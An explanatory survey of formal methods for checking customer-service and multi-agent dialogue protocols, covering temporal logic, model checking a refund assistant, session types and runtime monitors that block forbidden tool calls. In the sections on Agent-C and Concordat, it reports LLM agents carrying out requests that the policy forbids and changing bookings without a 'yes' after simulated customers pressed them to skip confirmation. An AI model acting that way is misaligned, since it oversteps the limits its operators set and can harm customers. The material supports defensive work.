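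The patterns cover much, but not all, of a realistic policy. Three of the eight rules in the refund policy that Mohammadi gave to automated judges are precedence rules, such as looking up an order before judging it. Another rule requires the agent to refund exactly the amount that the eligibility check authorised. LTLf cannot compare two amounts, so the designer must define a proposition such as "the amount is correct" and leave the comparison to another program.

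### How formulas go wrong

People make many mistakes in temporal logic, even after training. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested two groups of students on a logic course and a group of researchers who had worked with LTL. When translating English into formulas, the students got 47% of their answers wrong and the researchers 28%. All three groups did better at translating formulas into English, with error rates between 15% and 24%.

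One kind of mistake produces a formula that holds *vacuously*, because its trigger never occurs. "If p then q" is true whenever p is false. Suppose the designer forgets the "always" in rule 3 and writes request → F outcome. The assistant greets a customer, ignores her request and lets her leave:

{} {request} {}

The formula holds because it applies only to turn 1, which contains no request. A missing "always" was the most common error that Greenman and colleagues found in formulas written from English. The correct formula can also hold vacuously, if the program that reads the messages fails to recognise "I want my money back" as a request and leaves no request in the trace. A designer can guard against this by using the checker to search for a conversation in which the trigger occurs. If there is none, the formula's success is not evidence that the system handles requests correctly.

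Another mistake is to lose track of whose identity the assistant checked. Ana proves who she is and then asks for a refund on an order that belongs to her neighbour Ben. The assistant pays it:

{identified(Ana)} {request(Ben)} {refund(Ben)}

Without account labels, the formula ¬refund W identified accepts this conversation because an identification came before the payment. With the labels, the copy of rule 1 for Ben's account rejects it. A retail policy in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* has a similar problem. It requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formal condition accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". The paper describes this as a faithful translation, but the condition alone would also accept somebody else's gift card, so the payment tool has to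 check the owner.

Confusing "next" with "eventually" has the opposite effect and makes the checker reject good conversations. G(request → X outcome) requires an outcome in the turn right after each request. It rejects this perfectly good conversation:

{request} {identified} {refund}

If the shop enforced this formula together with rule 1, an assistant that needed a turn to check a customer's identity could only refuse her or hand her over. The mistake is easy to make in English because "after" can mean immediately afterwards or at any later time. Greenman and colleagues taught one group of students with a tool that called X "after". The name caused confusion, and changing it to "next_state" seems to have helped.

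### Language models as translators

A team without a logician might ask a language model to write the formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested this in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, using 15 requirements from seven real software documents. They gave six models two worked examples each, had every model translate each requirement five times in separate sessions, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. The probability of a correct formula on a single attempt ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. If errors are independent, even GPT-5.2 would get all four rules in a set of four right only about 47% of the time.

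The models did best when a requirement's wording closely matched a temporal operator. They correctly translated a requirement to keep retrying a failed call setup until one of several conditions occurred in every attempt. They correctly translated a shorter requirement, which permitted a manual override except under two conditions, in only 17% of attempts. They often wrote that the system permits an override if neither condition holds, which does not forbid an override when one of them does. The same mistake at the shop would turn "refunds are allowed except after 30 days" into G(¬late → allowed), which is vacuously true of late orders and so does not forbid refunding them. Asking again did not reliably help, because four of the six models got the override requirement wrong in all five attempts.

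These percentages are a rough guide for the shop because they come from only 15 requirements, none of them from a customer-service policy, and newer models may do better. Matching a formula to the right facts is also difficult. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, tested the best of three translation systems on sentences with placeholders in place of the phrases for facts, such as "prop_1 until prop_2". It got every formula right on their three new datasets. When it also had to find those phrases and match them to facts in a simulated warehouse, rescue mission or road network, its accuracy fell to between 46% and 60%. The shop would face the same problem in deciding whether "verified customer" means someone who has logged in or someone whose email address matches the order.

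Correct syntax is little evidence of correct meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a specialised translator whose output was well formed in 93.7% of cases but had the intended meaning in only 27.8%. On the same test, older general-purpose models such as GPT-4o gave the intended meaning in 7% to 15% of cases. These results cannot be compared directly with Newcomb and Ochoa's because the tests differ too much. Results are also poor for CTL, the branching-time logic that rule 4 needs. Newcomb and Ochoa cite an earlier CTL system that reached 46.4% accuracy after special training, while a language model prompted with examples reached 2%.

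Someone who cannot read a formula can still test it on sample conversations. English and colleagues supply two traces with each requirement, one that the correct formula accepts and one that it rejects. Their best system's formulas handled both traces correctly almost exactly as often as they matched the reference formula. A shop manager could therefore test a proposed version of rule 1 with two short conversations in which Ana proves her identity. In one she gets her own refund, and in the other she gets Ben's.

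## Modelling a dialogue protocol and checking every path

A model checker cannot search a live assistant directly, so the designer describes the assistant as a *transition system*, a set of states and the moves between them, and the checker tests the formula against that description. A good description leaves out most of what the assistant does and keeps only what affects the possible moves or the rules being checked.

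### A model of the refund assistant

Four variables are enough for a first model:

| Variable | Possible values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | opening, identification, choosing an order, confirmation, follow-up, closed | 6 |
| Identity | on account A or B, with the "identified" flag on or off | 4 |
| Order | none named, eligible, ineligible | 3 |
| Refund | none, offered, paid | 3 |

These values allow 6 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 216 combinations. Account A is the one the conversation starts on, and B stands for any other account.

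Each move is one turn. When a customer asks for a refund, the assistant asks for her details. Correct details turn the flag on and let her name an order, while wrong details leave the state unchanged. If the order is eligible, the assistant offers a refund, which she can accept or decline. If it is ineligible, the assistant refuses. Either way, she can then ask about another order. Once she has made a request, she can also switch to the other account, which clears the order and any offer. She can leave or ask for a human at any point until the conversation closes.

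The model contains no probabilities. Wherever a customer has several options, the checker follows all of them, so the result covers adaptive users as long as their messages correspond to moves in the model. The checker treats the shop's records the same way. It can't determine whether an order is eligible, so it checks both possibilities.

The checker starts from the opening, follows every move, and reaches only 25 of the 216 combinations. The other 191 states never occur. For instance, no conversation has a paid refund in its opening phase.

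Now suppose the developer forgot to make the program turn the flag off and ask for details again when a customer switches accounts. The flag stays on, so the assistant goes straight to asking which order she means. A tester who proves her identity and gets a refund on the same account will not see the fault, whichever account she uses.

Inspecting the states one at a time does not reveal the fault either, because the faulty assistant and the correct one have the same 25 reachable states and differ only in how a conversation can get to them. For example, "on account B with the flag on" is a normal state after B's owner has proved his identity.

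### From a formula to a counterexample

Rule 1 for account B is the formula ¬refund(B) W identified(B). The checker begins by negating it:

¬identified(B) U (refund(B) ∧ ¬identified(B))

This formula describes the conversations that break rule 1, in which B's owner remains unidentified up to and including a turn that pays a refund on B. Rule 1 holds for the model exactly when no such conversation exists, so the checker disproves the rule if it finds one.

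The checker then turns the negated formula into an automaton that reads a conversation turn by turn. This one has three states:

- It starts in *waiting*, and most turns leave it there.
- A turn that identifies B's owner takes it to *safe*, where it stays.
- A turn that pays a refund on B while it is still waiting takes it to *violated*.

Next, the checker combines the model and the automaton into a *product*. Each state of the product is a pair, such as "on account B, flag on, choosing an order" with "waiting". Each move combines a turn of the conversation with the automaton's response to the facts of that turn. The automaton adds memory that the model lacks, so being on account B with the flag on belongs to one pair if B's owner has proved his identity and to a different pair if he has not.

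The product has at most 216 × 3 = 648 pairs. The checker searches it from the opening outwards, looking at everything one turn away, then two turns away, and so on. It skips pairs that it has already visited, and notes for each new pair how it got there. When it reaches a pair that contains "violated", it follows these notes back to the opening and prints the path. In the faulty model, the path has five turns:

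| Turn | What happens | Account and flag | Facts about identity and payment | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana asks for a refund, and the assistant asks for her details. | A, off | none | waiting |
| 2 | She proves that she owns account A. | A, on | identified(A) | waiting |
| 3 | She says the order is on another account and gives Ben's email address. | B, on | none | waiting |
| 4 | She names a toaster that Ben bought, and the assistant offers a refund. | B, on | none | waiting |
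| 5 | She accepts, and the assistant pays. | B, on | refund(B) | violated |

The search checks shorter paths first, so no conversation shorter than this counterexample breaks the rule. Its short length makes it easy to read, and the cause is visible in turn 3, where the account changes but the flag stays the same.

After the developer changes the switch so that it turns the flag off, the search visits 39 pairs and then finds no new ones. None of the 39 contains "violated". A customer in the model can keep talking forever, but she can only return to pairs that the checker has already seen, so this short search covers conversations of every length. Checking rule 1 for account A requires a separate run.

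Checking rule 3, which requires an outcome for every request, needs a different search. A request that never gets an outcome appears in the model as a loop, so the checker looks for a loop that a conversation can enter and repeat forever. It finds one, because a customer can keep giving wrong details. The shop could hand her over after three failures, but she could still switch between the accounts forever. Limiting the length of the whole conversation would remove both loops, but the model would need a variable that counts turns.

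Rule 4 is written in CTL, and the checker tests it by working backwards. It marks every state with a handover one move away, then every state with a move to a marked state, and continues until there are no more states to mark. The formula AG EF handover holds if every reachable state is marked. It fails in the refund model because no moves are possible in the 12 reachable states whose phase is "closed". The shop has to limit the requirement to conversations that are still open.

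### Conversations that get stuck

When several programs communicate, each may end up waiting for a message that another will never send. This is a *deadlock*, and it often depends on an order of events that nobody thought to test. Most published work on checking dialogue protocols is about finding deadlocks or a related fault, the endless loop.

Walton wrote his bargaining protocol in his own small language, MAP (Multi-Agent dialogue Protocols). A MAP protocol describes a *scene*, such as a sale, in which every agent keeps one role, such as buyer or seller. Each role has methods that combine sending, receiving and deciding. "A then B" does B only if A succeeds, "A or B" does B only if A fails, and "waitfor" repeats a step until it succeeds or a time limit runs out. The buyer's deliberation uses "or" to link three options. If the procedure for accepting fails, the buyer tries to make a counter-offer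 and wait, and if that fails too, it rejects the offer. The procedures that make these decisions are defined outside the protocol.

To check a protocol, Walton translated it into Promela, the input language of the model checker SPIN. Each agent becomes a process with a buffer for incoming messages. A MAP agent can pick any message that fits, but Promela delivers messages strictly in order of arrival, so the translated process takes all the messages out of its buffer, keeps the first that fits and puts the rest back. Because Promela has no equivalent of MAP's rules about failure, the translation adds a variable that records a failure and makes the process skip ahead to the next alternative. Each outside decision becomes the arbitrary choice between success and failure described earlier.

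The property was that all the agents eventually reach a proper end:

G F(end₁ ∧ end₂ ∧ …)

A failed process must not count as finished, so Walton preceded each end state with a test that blocks the process if the failure variable is on. When the seller's price procedure failed, this test kept the seller from reaching its end state. That made the formula false, which is how SPIN detected the failure.

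Language models now write such protocols and make the same kind of mistakes. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 descriptions of 48 tasks in which three to seven agents share resources and exchange messages. The model listed the agents, locks and message channels, then wrote each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation similar to pseudocode. A program translated the steps into TLA+, a specification language for concurrent systems, and TLA+'s checker, TLC, searched for violations. Whenever TLC found one, the language model used the counterexample to revise the protocol.

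Thirty of the 48 protocols passed at the first attempt, and the rest passed after at most four repairs. Fourteen of the 16 easy tasks passed at the first attempt, but only 4 of the 16 hard ones did. Of the 29 repairs, 20 dealt with deadlocks. The problems came from messages. The nine tasks that involved only locks (which stop two agents from using the same resource at once) needed no repair, because the model reliably used the textbook method of acquiring locks in a fixed order.

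One deadlock, with a 97-step counterexample, involved seven agents writing a survey paper: four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor. The analyst stopped after answering one request from each researcher. The reviewer then sent one researcher back to revise, and this researcher asked the analyst for more data, but the analyst was no longer running. The researcher waited for the analyst, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. The repaired analyst records which researchers have finished instead of counting requests. After a similar repair to the reviewer, TLC searched 7.7 million states without finding a violation. A refund assistant could have the same fault if it relied on a warehouse agent that shuts down after checking one return per conversation. A customer returning two parcels would be left waiting for an answer about the second.

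The purpose of a dialogue determines whether an endless loop is a fault. Xia and colleagues did not check for loops because a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting a draft. In the command dialogues that Medellin and colleagues studied, by contrast, an argument that never ends leaves a command neither accepted nor refused.

They also tried to check for loops by testing whether every path eventually reaches an outcome. However, the formula they give in the notation of NuSMV, a model checker for CTL, requires every possible next move from every state to lead straight to an outcome. Any dialogue longer than one move violates this requirement, with or without a loop. The protocol's state diagram does show loops, but NuSMV's result for this formula does not establish that they exist.

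### What each party can bring about

Medellin and colleagues used CTL to check which outcomes two agents could still reach in their command dialogue. Their model had the dialogue's nine states and an extra error state for illegal moves. They found that a dialogue can reach every outcome, and that the receiver can still accept a command after questioning it. They also confirmed that the protocol has no direct move from the state where the receiver has questioned the commander to the one where it has challenged the commander. An agent could use the same method before a dialogue to find out whether it can avoid making a concession.

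The model has nine states, so a reader can answer most of these questions by looking at the diagram. Medellin and colleagues acknowledge this for one of them but reply that inspection will not work for larger protocols. Their own protocol is larger than the model, which leaves out the distinctions between kinds of question and challenge. If every kind is counted separately, the receiver has 76 possible moves.

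For a dispute, it is more useful to know whether one side can force an outcome. Jha and colleagues studied debates in which a proponent and an opponent take turns making arguments that attack one another. Suppose a customer claims that her kettle arrived cracked, and the shop replies that she dropped it. She answers with the courier's photo, and she wins if no argument attacks it.

For the strictest kind of win, Jha and colleagues use ATL. The formula requires that the proponent have a strategy that always leads, after finitely many moves, to an argument the opponent cannot attack:

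⟨⟨proponent⟩⟩F(AG played(a₁) ∨ AG played(a₂) ∨ …)

Here played(a) means that *a* is the proponent's argument and the latest in the debate. If played(a) stays true on every path, the opponent has no reply.

In a weaker kind of win, the debate can go on forever, as long as the proponent always has an answer and the two players never use the same argument. Checking this requires comparing what happens under different opponent strategies. Jha and colleagues think ATL probably cannot express this comparison, so they use the more powerful strategy logic. This makes checking much harder, as the running times below show.

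### State explosion

The refund model is tiny, but small additions can make it large. Suppose the assistant's replies also depend on ten yes/no facts, such as whether the customer paid by gift card or has sent the item back. Each fact doubles the number of combinations, so ten facts increase it from 216 to 221,184. Ten more would give about 226 million. Simultaneous conversations also multiply the states. Two customers talking to two copies of the original assistant produce 216² = 46,656 combinations, and three customers produce about 10 million. Researchers call this growth *state explosion*.

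Chatbots that remember what a customer said earlier have so many branches that testing every flow is not feasible, according to Silva, Rodrigues and Canedo (2023). *A Modeling Strategy for the Verification of Context-Oriented Chatbot Conversational Flows* provides templates for translating a chatbot's design into models for the Uppaal model checker, so that developers can check the flow before they build the bot. A few developers with different levels of expertise tried the method and found it helpful for prototyping and refining requirements. This is evidence that developers can use such models, but their opinions do not show how many faults the models reveal.

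Language models may make the modelling easier. *UPPAAi* (2026) connects a language model to Uppaal so that the language model can build, explain and debug Uppaal models. In the case studies, the assistant fixed long-standing bugs within a single session, but each case study covers only one session with one language model.

A modern checker can easily handle a few million states. TLC checked each of the final protocols of Xia and colleagues in under a minute, including the largest, which had 7.7 million states. The number of states only roughly predicts checking time, since the largest protocol took 45 seconds and one with 2.1 million states took 57. *Formal Analysis of the Contract Automata Runtime Environment with Uppaal* (2025) describes software that is harder to check, in which an orchestrator coordinates several services. Even small configurations had hundreds of millions of states,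 and exhaustive checking was limited to these.

Jha and colleagues measured the growth on randomly generated debates, giving each check half an hour. For debates with many attacks, the ATL check took 1.4 seconds on average with 20 arguments, 12 seconds with 40 and about 1,530 seconds with 60. With 80 arguments, it ran out of time before listing the reachable states. The strategy logic check ran out of memory at ten arguments on a machine with 16 GB. Programs written specifically to solve argumentation problems gave the same answers in less than a tenth of a second. For a narrow, well-studied question, a specialised solver is probably a better first choice than a general model checker.

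Part of this explosion looks avoidable by removing variables that cannot affect the answer, which is usually the easiest remedy. Each state in these debate models includes the set of all attacks made so far. A dense debate with 80 arguments has thousands of possible attacks, so the number of possible sets is astronomical. But by the published definitions, neither the rules of the debate nor the ATL formula refers to this set. A model without it would need to store only whose turn it is and each player's latest argument, which allows about 13,000 states for 80 arguments.

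Other remedies leave the model unchanged and shorten the search. SPIN uses *partial-order reduction*, which skips redundant orderings of moves that do not affect each other. Two five-turn conversations can interleave in 252 orders, but if they share nothing, the checker can follow only one. SPIN also creates states only when the search reaches them, so it can stop at the first violation without building the whole product.

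*Symbolic model checking* works with sets of states instead of listing states one by one. NuSMV can store a set as a yes/no function of the variables, using a compact structure called a binary decision diagram. The "identified" flag is on in 110,592 of the 221,184 combinations, but describing that set takes only one test. Some functions have no compact diagram, so the method can still run out of memory.

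*Bounded model checking* looks only for counterexamples up to a chosen length. It converts the search into one large logical formula and passes this to a solver. The faulty account switch takes five turns to reach, so a search limited to four would miss it.

For larger configurations, the contract automata study used *statistical model checking*, which simulates random runs and estimates how often a property holds. This took a few seconds on an ordinary laptop. But the result is an estimate that depends on the model's probabilities for each move.

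### What abstraction costs

Every model leaves something out, and the omission can distort the result in either direction.

A model may allow conversations that the real system would prevent. The refund model keeps no record of an order once the customer asks about another one. She can therefore get a refund on a kettle, ask about another order, and then name the kettle again. The checker tries both answers about eligibility, so it also follows the path on which the kettle is still eligible and reports a double refund, which violates rule 2. Somebody has to examine the counterexample to find out whether it is a false alarm, as it would be if the shop's real order system marks the kettle as refunded. If so, the designer can add a variable for "already refunded" and run the check again.

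Extra conversations in the model do not invalidate a successful check of rule 1, because the checker has searched all the real conversations too. They can invalidate a successful check of rule 4. If the model treats the availability of staff as an arbitrary choice, the checker will find a path on which somebody answers and report that customers can reach a human, even if the real desk is never staffed. A proof that something *can* happen is reliable only if the paths it uses exist in the real system.

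A model may also omit conversations that the real system allows. The refund model has two accounts, so it would miss a fault that appears only when a customer switches among three. Walton's limit of 50 bargaining cycles similarly excludes longer negotiations. Xia and colleagues normally capped each message queue at three messages, but they had TLC report any run that would exceed the cap rather than silently omit it.

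The pressure to finish a check can lead a designer to simplify too much. Xia and colleagues made five of their repairs because a search ran out of time. They lowered the queue limit or simplified how the model treated retries, even though the agents still made full retries when they carried out the task. One of the hard manufacturing tasks is listed as a success with 775,000 states, but when they later checked it with queues of three, five and seven messages, the search failed to finish within five minutes each time. They acknowledge that such repairs can remove behaviour that the original task was meant to include.

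Some abstractions leave out the details needed to check a property. Walton's model used arbitrary choices in place of the agents' decision procedures, so it could not be used to check how a negotiation ends. He was able to check properties of this kind by writing the decision procedures into the model by hand, but this required detailed knowledge of how the translation works.

### What a pass proves

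A successful check proves only that the model satisfies the formula, so the deployed assistant may still violate it. For example, a developer may correct the account switch in the model while the live program keeps a second copy of the "identified" flag in the customer's browser session. The model doesn't contain that copy, so no search of the model can reveal the problem.

Walton reduced this gap by making MAP protocols executable, so that agents run the same protocol that he translated for SPIN. The translation must still be correct, and the decision procedures remain outside the proof. The gap is wider when language models carry out the protocol. Xia and colleagues put the verified steps into the agents' prompts. Across 15 tasks, 14.1% of runs with verified protocols ended in a deadlock or an unproductive loop, compared with 31.1% of runs with protocols that had failed the check. TLC had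 shown that the verified protocols could not deadlock, within the limits of the formal model. However, a runtime monitor checked only whether the agents used permitted channels and locks, and nothing forced them to take the steps in the verified order.

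## Holding the running system to the protocol

A verified protocol protects customers only if the live assistant follows it, and Xia and colleagues found that putting the protocol in a language model's prompt does not ensure this. A shop can sometimes prove before launch that its program conforms to the protocol. Otherwise, the shop can watch the program with a runtime monitor, and can also block forbidden moves before they take effect.

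### Levels of conformance

Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2003), in *Protocol Conformance for Logic-based Agents*, define three levels of conformance for two agents that take turns:

- A *weakly conformant* agent never makes an illegal move.
- An *exhaustively conformant* agent also makes at least one legal move in reply to every legal message.
- A *robustly conformant* agent also answers every illegal message with a special move, such as "not understood".

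An agent that never says anything is weakly conformant. In a Dutch auction, where the seller lowers the price until somebody accepts, silence does no harm because it means "no". In some protocols for argument, silence counts as consent, so an agent that fails to reply may concede a claim by accident. For the refund assistant, weak conformance is enough for rules 1 and 2, which only forbid things. Rule 3 requires an outcome for every request, so it needs at least exhaustive conformance.

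Even that may not be enough. *Competent Agents and Customising Protocols* argues that a competent agent must also be able to reach particular states of the dialogue. An assistant that refuses every refund request always gives an answer the protocol allows, but it never reaches the state in which a customer gets a refund.

Endriss and colleagues prove weak conformance for agents that follow explicit rules of the form "on receiving this message, if this private condition holds, send that reply". The check ignores the private conditions and collects every reply the agent could give to each message. If the protocol allows all of them, the agent is weakly conformant whichever conditions hold. Suppose the refund protocol lets the assistant answer an order number with an offer, a refusal or a handover. The assistant makes an offer if the order is eligible and refuses if not. The protocol allows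 both replies, so the proof doesn't need the order records. Exhaustive conformance is harder to prove because it also requires showing that the conditions cover every case. If the order system is down and returns neither answer, this assistant sends no reply.

The method assumes that the latest message alone determines which replies are legal. According to Endriss and colleagues, many published protocols have this property or gain it once the designer renames a few moves. In the refund protocol, for example, "yes" after an offer and "yes" after "Shall I fetch a colleague?" would need different names.

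An agent can also fail the check without ever breaking the protocol. One example agent challenges statements from anyone it considers neither a friend nor an enemy, but the example protocol has no challenge move. The agent fails the check even if it considers everyone it meets a friend or an enemy and so never makes a challenge.

### Session types

*Session types* bring this kind of proof to ordinary program code. A compiler uses types to stop a program from adding a number to a name. A session type describes a conversation, and the compiler checks that the program sends and receives messages in the order the type specifies. Kohei Honda and colleagues developed the idea in the 1990s.

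In the usual notation, ! means "send", ? means "receive", ⊕ marks a choice this program makes, and & marks a choice the other party makes. The refund assistant could have this type, which leaves out handovers and covers one order:

- Start = ?request . !askDetails . Identify
- Identify = ?details . ⊕{wrong: Identify, identified: Order}
- Order = ?order . ⊕{refuse: end, offer: Answer}
- Answer = &{accept: !refund . end, decline: end}

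The assistant receives a request and asks for the customer's details. If the details are wrong, it waits for new ones. If they are right, it receives an order number and either refuses or makes an offer, which the customer accepts or declines. The program on the customer's side, such as a chat window with buttons, must have the mirror image of this type, which swaps "send" with "receive" and making a choice with responding to one.

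If both programs pass the type check, each sends only messages that the other is ready to receive at that point. They also cannot end up waiting for each other within this session. A version of the assistant that sends a refund before the identity check does not compile. This avoids the problem raised in the previous section, because the compiler checks the code that will run rather than a separate description of it.

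Type checking does not verify that messages are true. A faulty identity check that accepts any email address passes because it sends "identified" at the right moment. A program that passes can also compute forever between two messages. Two sessions that are each correct can still deadlock if the assistant and the warehouse wait for each other on different channels.

*Multiparty session types*, which Honda, Nobuko Yoshida and Marco Carbone introduced in 2008, can rule out such deadlocks when one protocol covers everyone involved. The designer writes a global protocol for the customer, the assistant and the payment program. *Projection*, an automatic step, turns this into a local type for each party, and the compiler checks each program separately. Projection fails if a party can't tell which branch of the protocol it is in. Suppose the customer tells only the assistant whether she accepts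 the offer, and the assistant contacts the payment program only if she does. After a refusal, the payment program would wait for a message that never comes, so the designer has to add a message telling it that the customer declined.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) points out that these methods assume every party is a program that a compiler can check, and a language model is not. ZipperGen, a recent system, works around this by treating each model call as a closed box inside a typed program and interpreting the output afterwards. The types then constrain the messages around the model but not the content of its replies.

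### What a monitor can decide

A runtime monitor needs no access to the code. After each turn, it gives one of three verdicts:

- *Violated* means that no continuation of the conversation can satisfy the specification.
- *Satisfied* means that every continuation will.
- *Undecided* means that either is still possible.

The table shows the verdicts on the shop's first three rules when an assistant refunds the same order twice:

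| Turn | Facts | Rule 1: identify before paying | Rule 2: one refund per order | Rule 3: every request gets an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | identified | satisfied | undecided | undecided |
| 3 | refund | satisfied | undecided | undecided |
| 4 | refund | satisfied | violated | undecided |

Rule 1 is settled for this account at turn 2, because nothing later can break it. Rule 2 stays undecided until a second refund breaks it. Rule 3 stays undecided even after the refund at turn 3, because the customer could ask again and get no answer.

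The monitor can give a final verdict on rule 3 when the conversation ends, but it never can if the chat thread has no definite end. Whatever has happened so far, the assistant might answer every request from now on, or it might ignore the next one forever. A property is *monitorable* if a definite verdict always remains possible, so rule 3 is not monitorable on an endless conversation. Some other liveness properties are, such as "the assistant eventually sends a receipt", which is satisfied as soon as the assistant sends one.

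Some monitors divide "undecided" into "currently satisfied" and "currently violated". Rule 3 would be currently violated after turn 1, when a request is open, and currently satisfied after turn 3, when none is. A shop employee could use this to find customers who are still waiting, but it doesn't predict the outcome.

### RV4Chatbot

The first monitors for conversations between people and chatbots worked with bots that classify each message by intent. Ferrando, Gatti and Mascardi (2023) built RV4Rasa for bots made with Rasa, an open-source framework. In 2024, Gatti and colleagues generalised it as RV4Chatbot and added a version for Dialogflow, Google's cloud service.

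In the general design, a wrapper around the bot's decision-making component sends the monitor each recognised intent along with its details, such as a position on the factory floor. The wrapper also sends the bot's chosen action before the bot carries it out. If the verdict is "violated", the bot explains the problem to the user and waits for a new message.

The Rasa version falls short of this design. In Rasa, components called policies propose the next action, and the monitor is added as another policy. It takes about 150 lines of code and three lines of configuration, but it can stop the bot only after a wrong action has run, which would be too late if the action were a refund. Gatti and colleagues accepted this limitation because the monitor was easy to add. Dialogflow had no suitable place for a monitor, so they wrote a script that redirects every message through an external program.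 This program checks with the monitor before it sends an answer or performs an action, so it can replace a forbidden action with an error message.

They wrote the rules in the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which describes permitted conversations as sequences, alternatives, repetitions and interleavings of events. Unlike LTLf, it has variables that store values from earlier events. One factory rule, roughly stated, forbids anyone from adding an object at position (x, y) after a user has added one there and the bot has confirmed it. The rule then applies again to the next object. The shop could use RML to state rule 2 once, with the order number as the variable.

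The factory rule, as printed, does not mention removing objects, so it treats a position as occupied even after the user has cleared it. A correctly working monitor would enforce this mistake in the specification.

Gatti and colleagues measured the overhead by repeating a scripted conversation of 12 messages with no monitor, with a dummy monitor that always approved, and with the real one. They describe the overhead as negligible but give no number for it, only a chart of the times. The bot recognised three intents, and a simple script stood in for the virtual factory, so the result is weak evidence about large bots with many rules. They also report that the monitor always worked as expected, but none of the 12 messages puts an object back on a cleared spot, so the test could not expose the missing removal event.

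### Agent-C

Agent-C, the system that *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* introduced in December 2025, checks a language model's tool calls before they run. Its Before and After constraints can refer to the arguments of calls. Before constraints can also refer to the results of earlier calls and the current state of the shop's records. Agent-C translates both kinds into first-order logic, which has variables and the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). A version of rule 1 becomes:

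∀t [tool(t) = pay → ∃t′ < t (tool(t′) = identify ∧ result(t′) = owner(order(t)))]

Every payment must follow an identity check that identifies the user as the owner of the order being refunded. This single formula covers all accounts and catches the case where Ana proves her identity and then asks for Ben's refund.

When the model writes a tool call, Agent-C proceeds in four steps:

1. It checks the format of the call and the type of each argument.
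2. It looks up the facts the constraints need, such as the owner of the order.
3. It adds the call to the record of the conversation and asks Z3, a solver for logical formulas, whether any continuation of that record satisfies all the constraints.
4. If one does, the tool runs. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. After a set number of failures, it records an error message, which the model reads before its next attempt.

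With an open-weight model, Agent-C can return to an earlier point in the text and choose different words. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again from the start. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B. The model completed 42% of retail tasks with the first method and 37% with the second, and its responses always complied with the policy under both.

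Agent-C blocks a call exactly when the call would make a monitor's verdict "violated". This works well for Before constraints but much less well for After constraints. Suppose the assistant must send a receipt after each payment. At the moment of payment, a later receipt is still possible, so Agent-C allows the payment. If the model then stops without sending a receipt, Agent-C reports an error, but the customer still has no receipt. One theorem proves that every call Agent-C allows keeps the record compliant, in the sense that the constraints can still be satisfied. Because a required later call may never be made, the theorem that whole runs are compliant covers only runs that end without such an error.

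The evaluation used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. The table gives the results without and with Agent-C. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

| Model and domain | Kept to the policy | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
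| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

In another 17 tasks per domain, the customer tried to get something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own carried out the harmful request in 29% of the retail cases, and with Agent-C it never did.

The theorems predict the 100%, so these figures mainly confirm that the software works. They don't show that the formal constraints capture everything in the written policy. The gains in completed tasks are also hard to interpret, because an unrestricted agent that did what the customer wanted but skipped a required step counts as a failure. Some of the improvement may come from turning such cases into compliant ones. Checking also increased the average task time with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

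### Withholding tools

Sikaroudi's Concordat takes a simpler approach and offers the model only the tools the protocol allows at each step. In its example of a refund agent, the model starts with just an identity check. If the check succeeds, the model gets a tool for proposing a refund, and a human then approves or rejects the payment. If the model calls a tool it hasn't been offered, Concordat returns an error without running the tool.

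Before the agent runs, Concordat also checks that every state in the protocol is reachable and has a path to a final state. If a developer extends the refund agent with an "instant refund" tool that skips the identity check, Concordat rejects the extension. However, it does not require an extension to keep every option of the original. An extension of the shop's assistant could remove the handover to a human and still pass, although it would break rule 4.

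Sikaroudi tested this approach on the rule in τ-bench's airline policy that an agent must get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. He instructed the simulated customers to respond to the first request for confirmation by telling the agent to stop asking and get on with it. The benchmark's standard agent made changes without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with GPT-4.1, while the Concordat agent never did. In the first set of Haiku runs, the benchmark still gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with a violation because the booking ended up as the customer wanted.

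The Concordat agent completed 105 of the 128 Haiku tasks, and the standard agent completed 112. On the 50 GPT-4.1 tasks, the Concordat agent completed 22 and the standard agent completed 20. Neither difference was statistically significant. With cooperative customers, neither agent broke the rule in a full set of Haiku runs, so a test without difficult customers would not have revealed the problem.

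### Checking messages between agents

A lighter kind of enforcement checks the form of each message without reasoning about the rest of the conversation. The software in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* sits between two negotiating agents and compares each message with a template and a short list of rules. For example, each offer must carry the next turn number, and neither agent may change the deadline. If a message breaks a firm rule, the software returns it to the sender. If a message is legal but looks like a mistake, such as an offer worse for the sender than its last one, the software delivers it with a warning.

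In 30 trials per setting, two agents had to divide two goods that they valued differently. The best division was worth 400 points and an even split was worth 300. With Llama 3.1 8B, switching on the checks raised the average result from 76% to 78% of the best possible value and reduced the standard deviation from 15 to 8 percentage points. With Llama 4 Scout, the average fell slightly and the standard deviation went from 6.6 to 5.8 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The checks may therefore make a weaker model more consistent, but there is little sign that they lead to better deals. The study did not measure how much delay they add.

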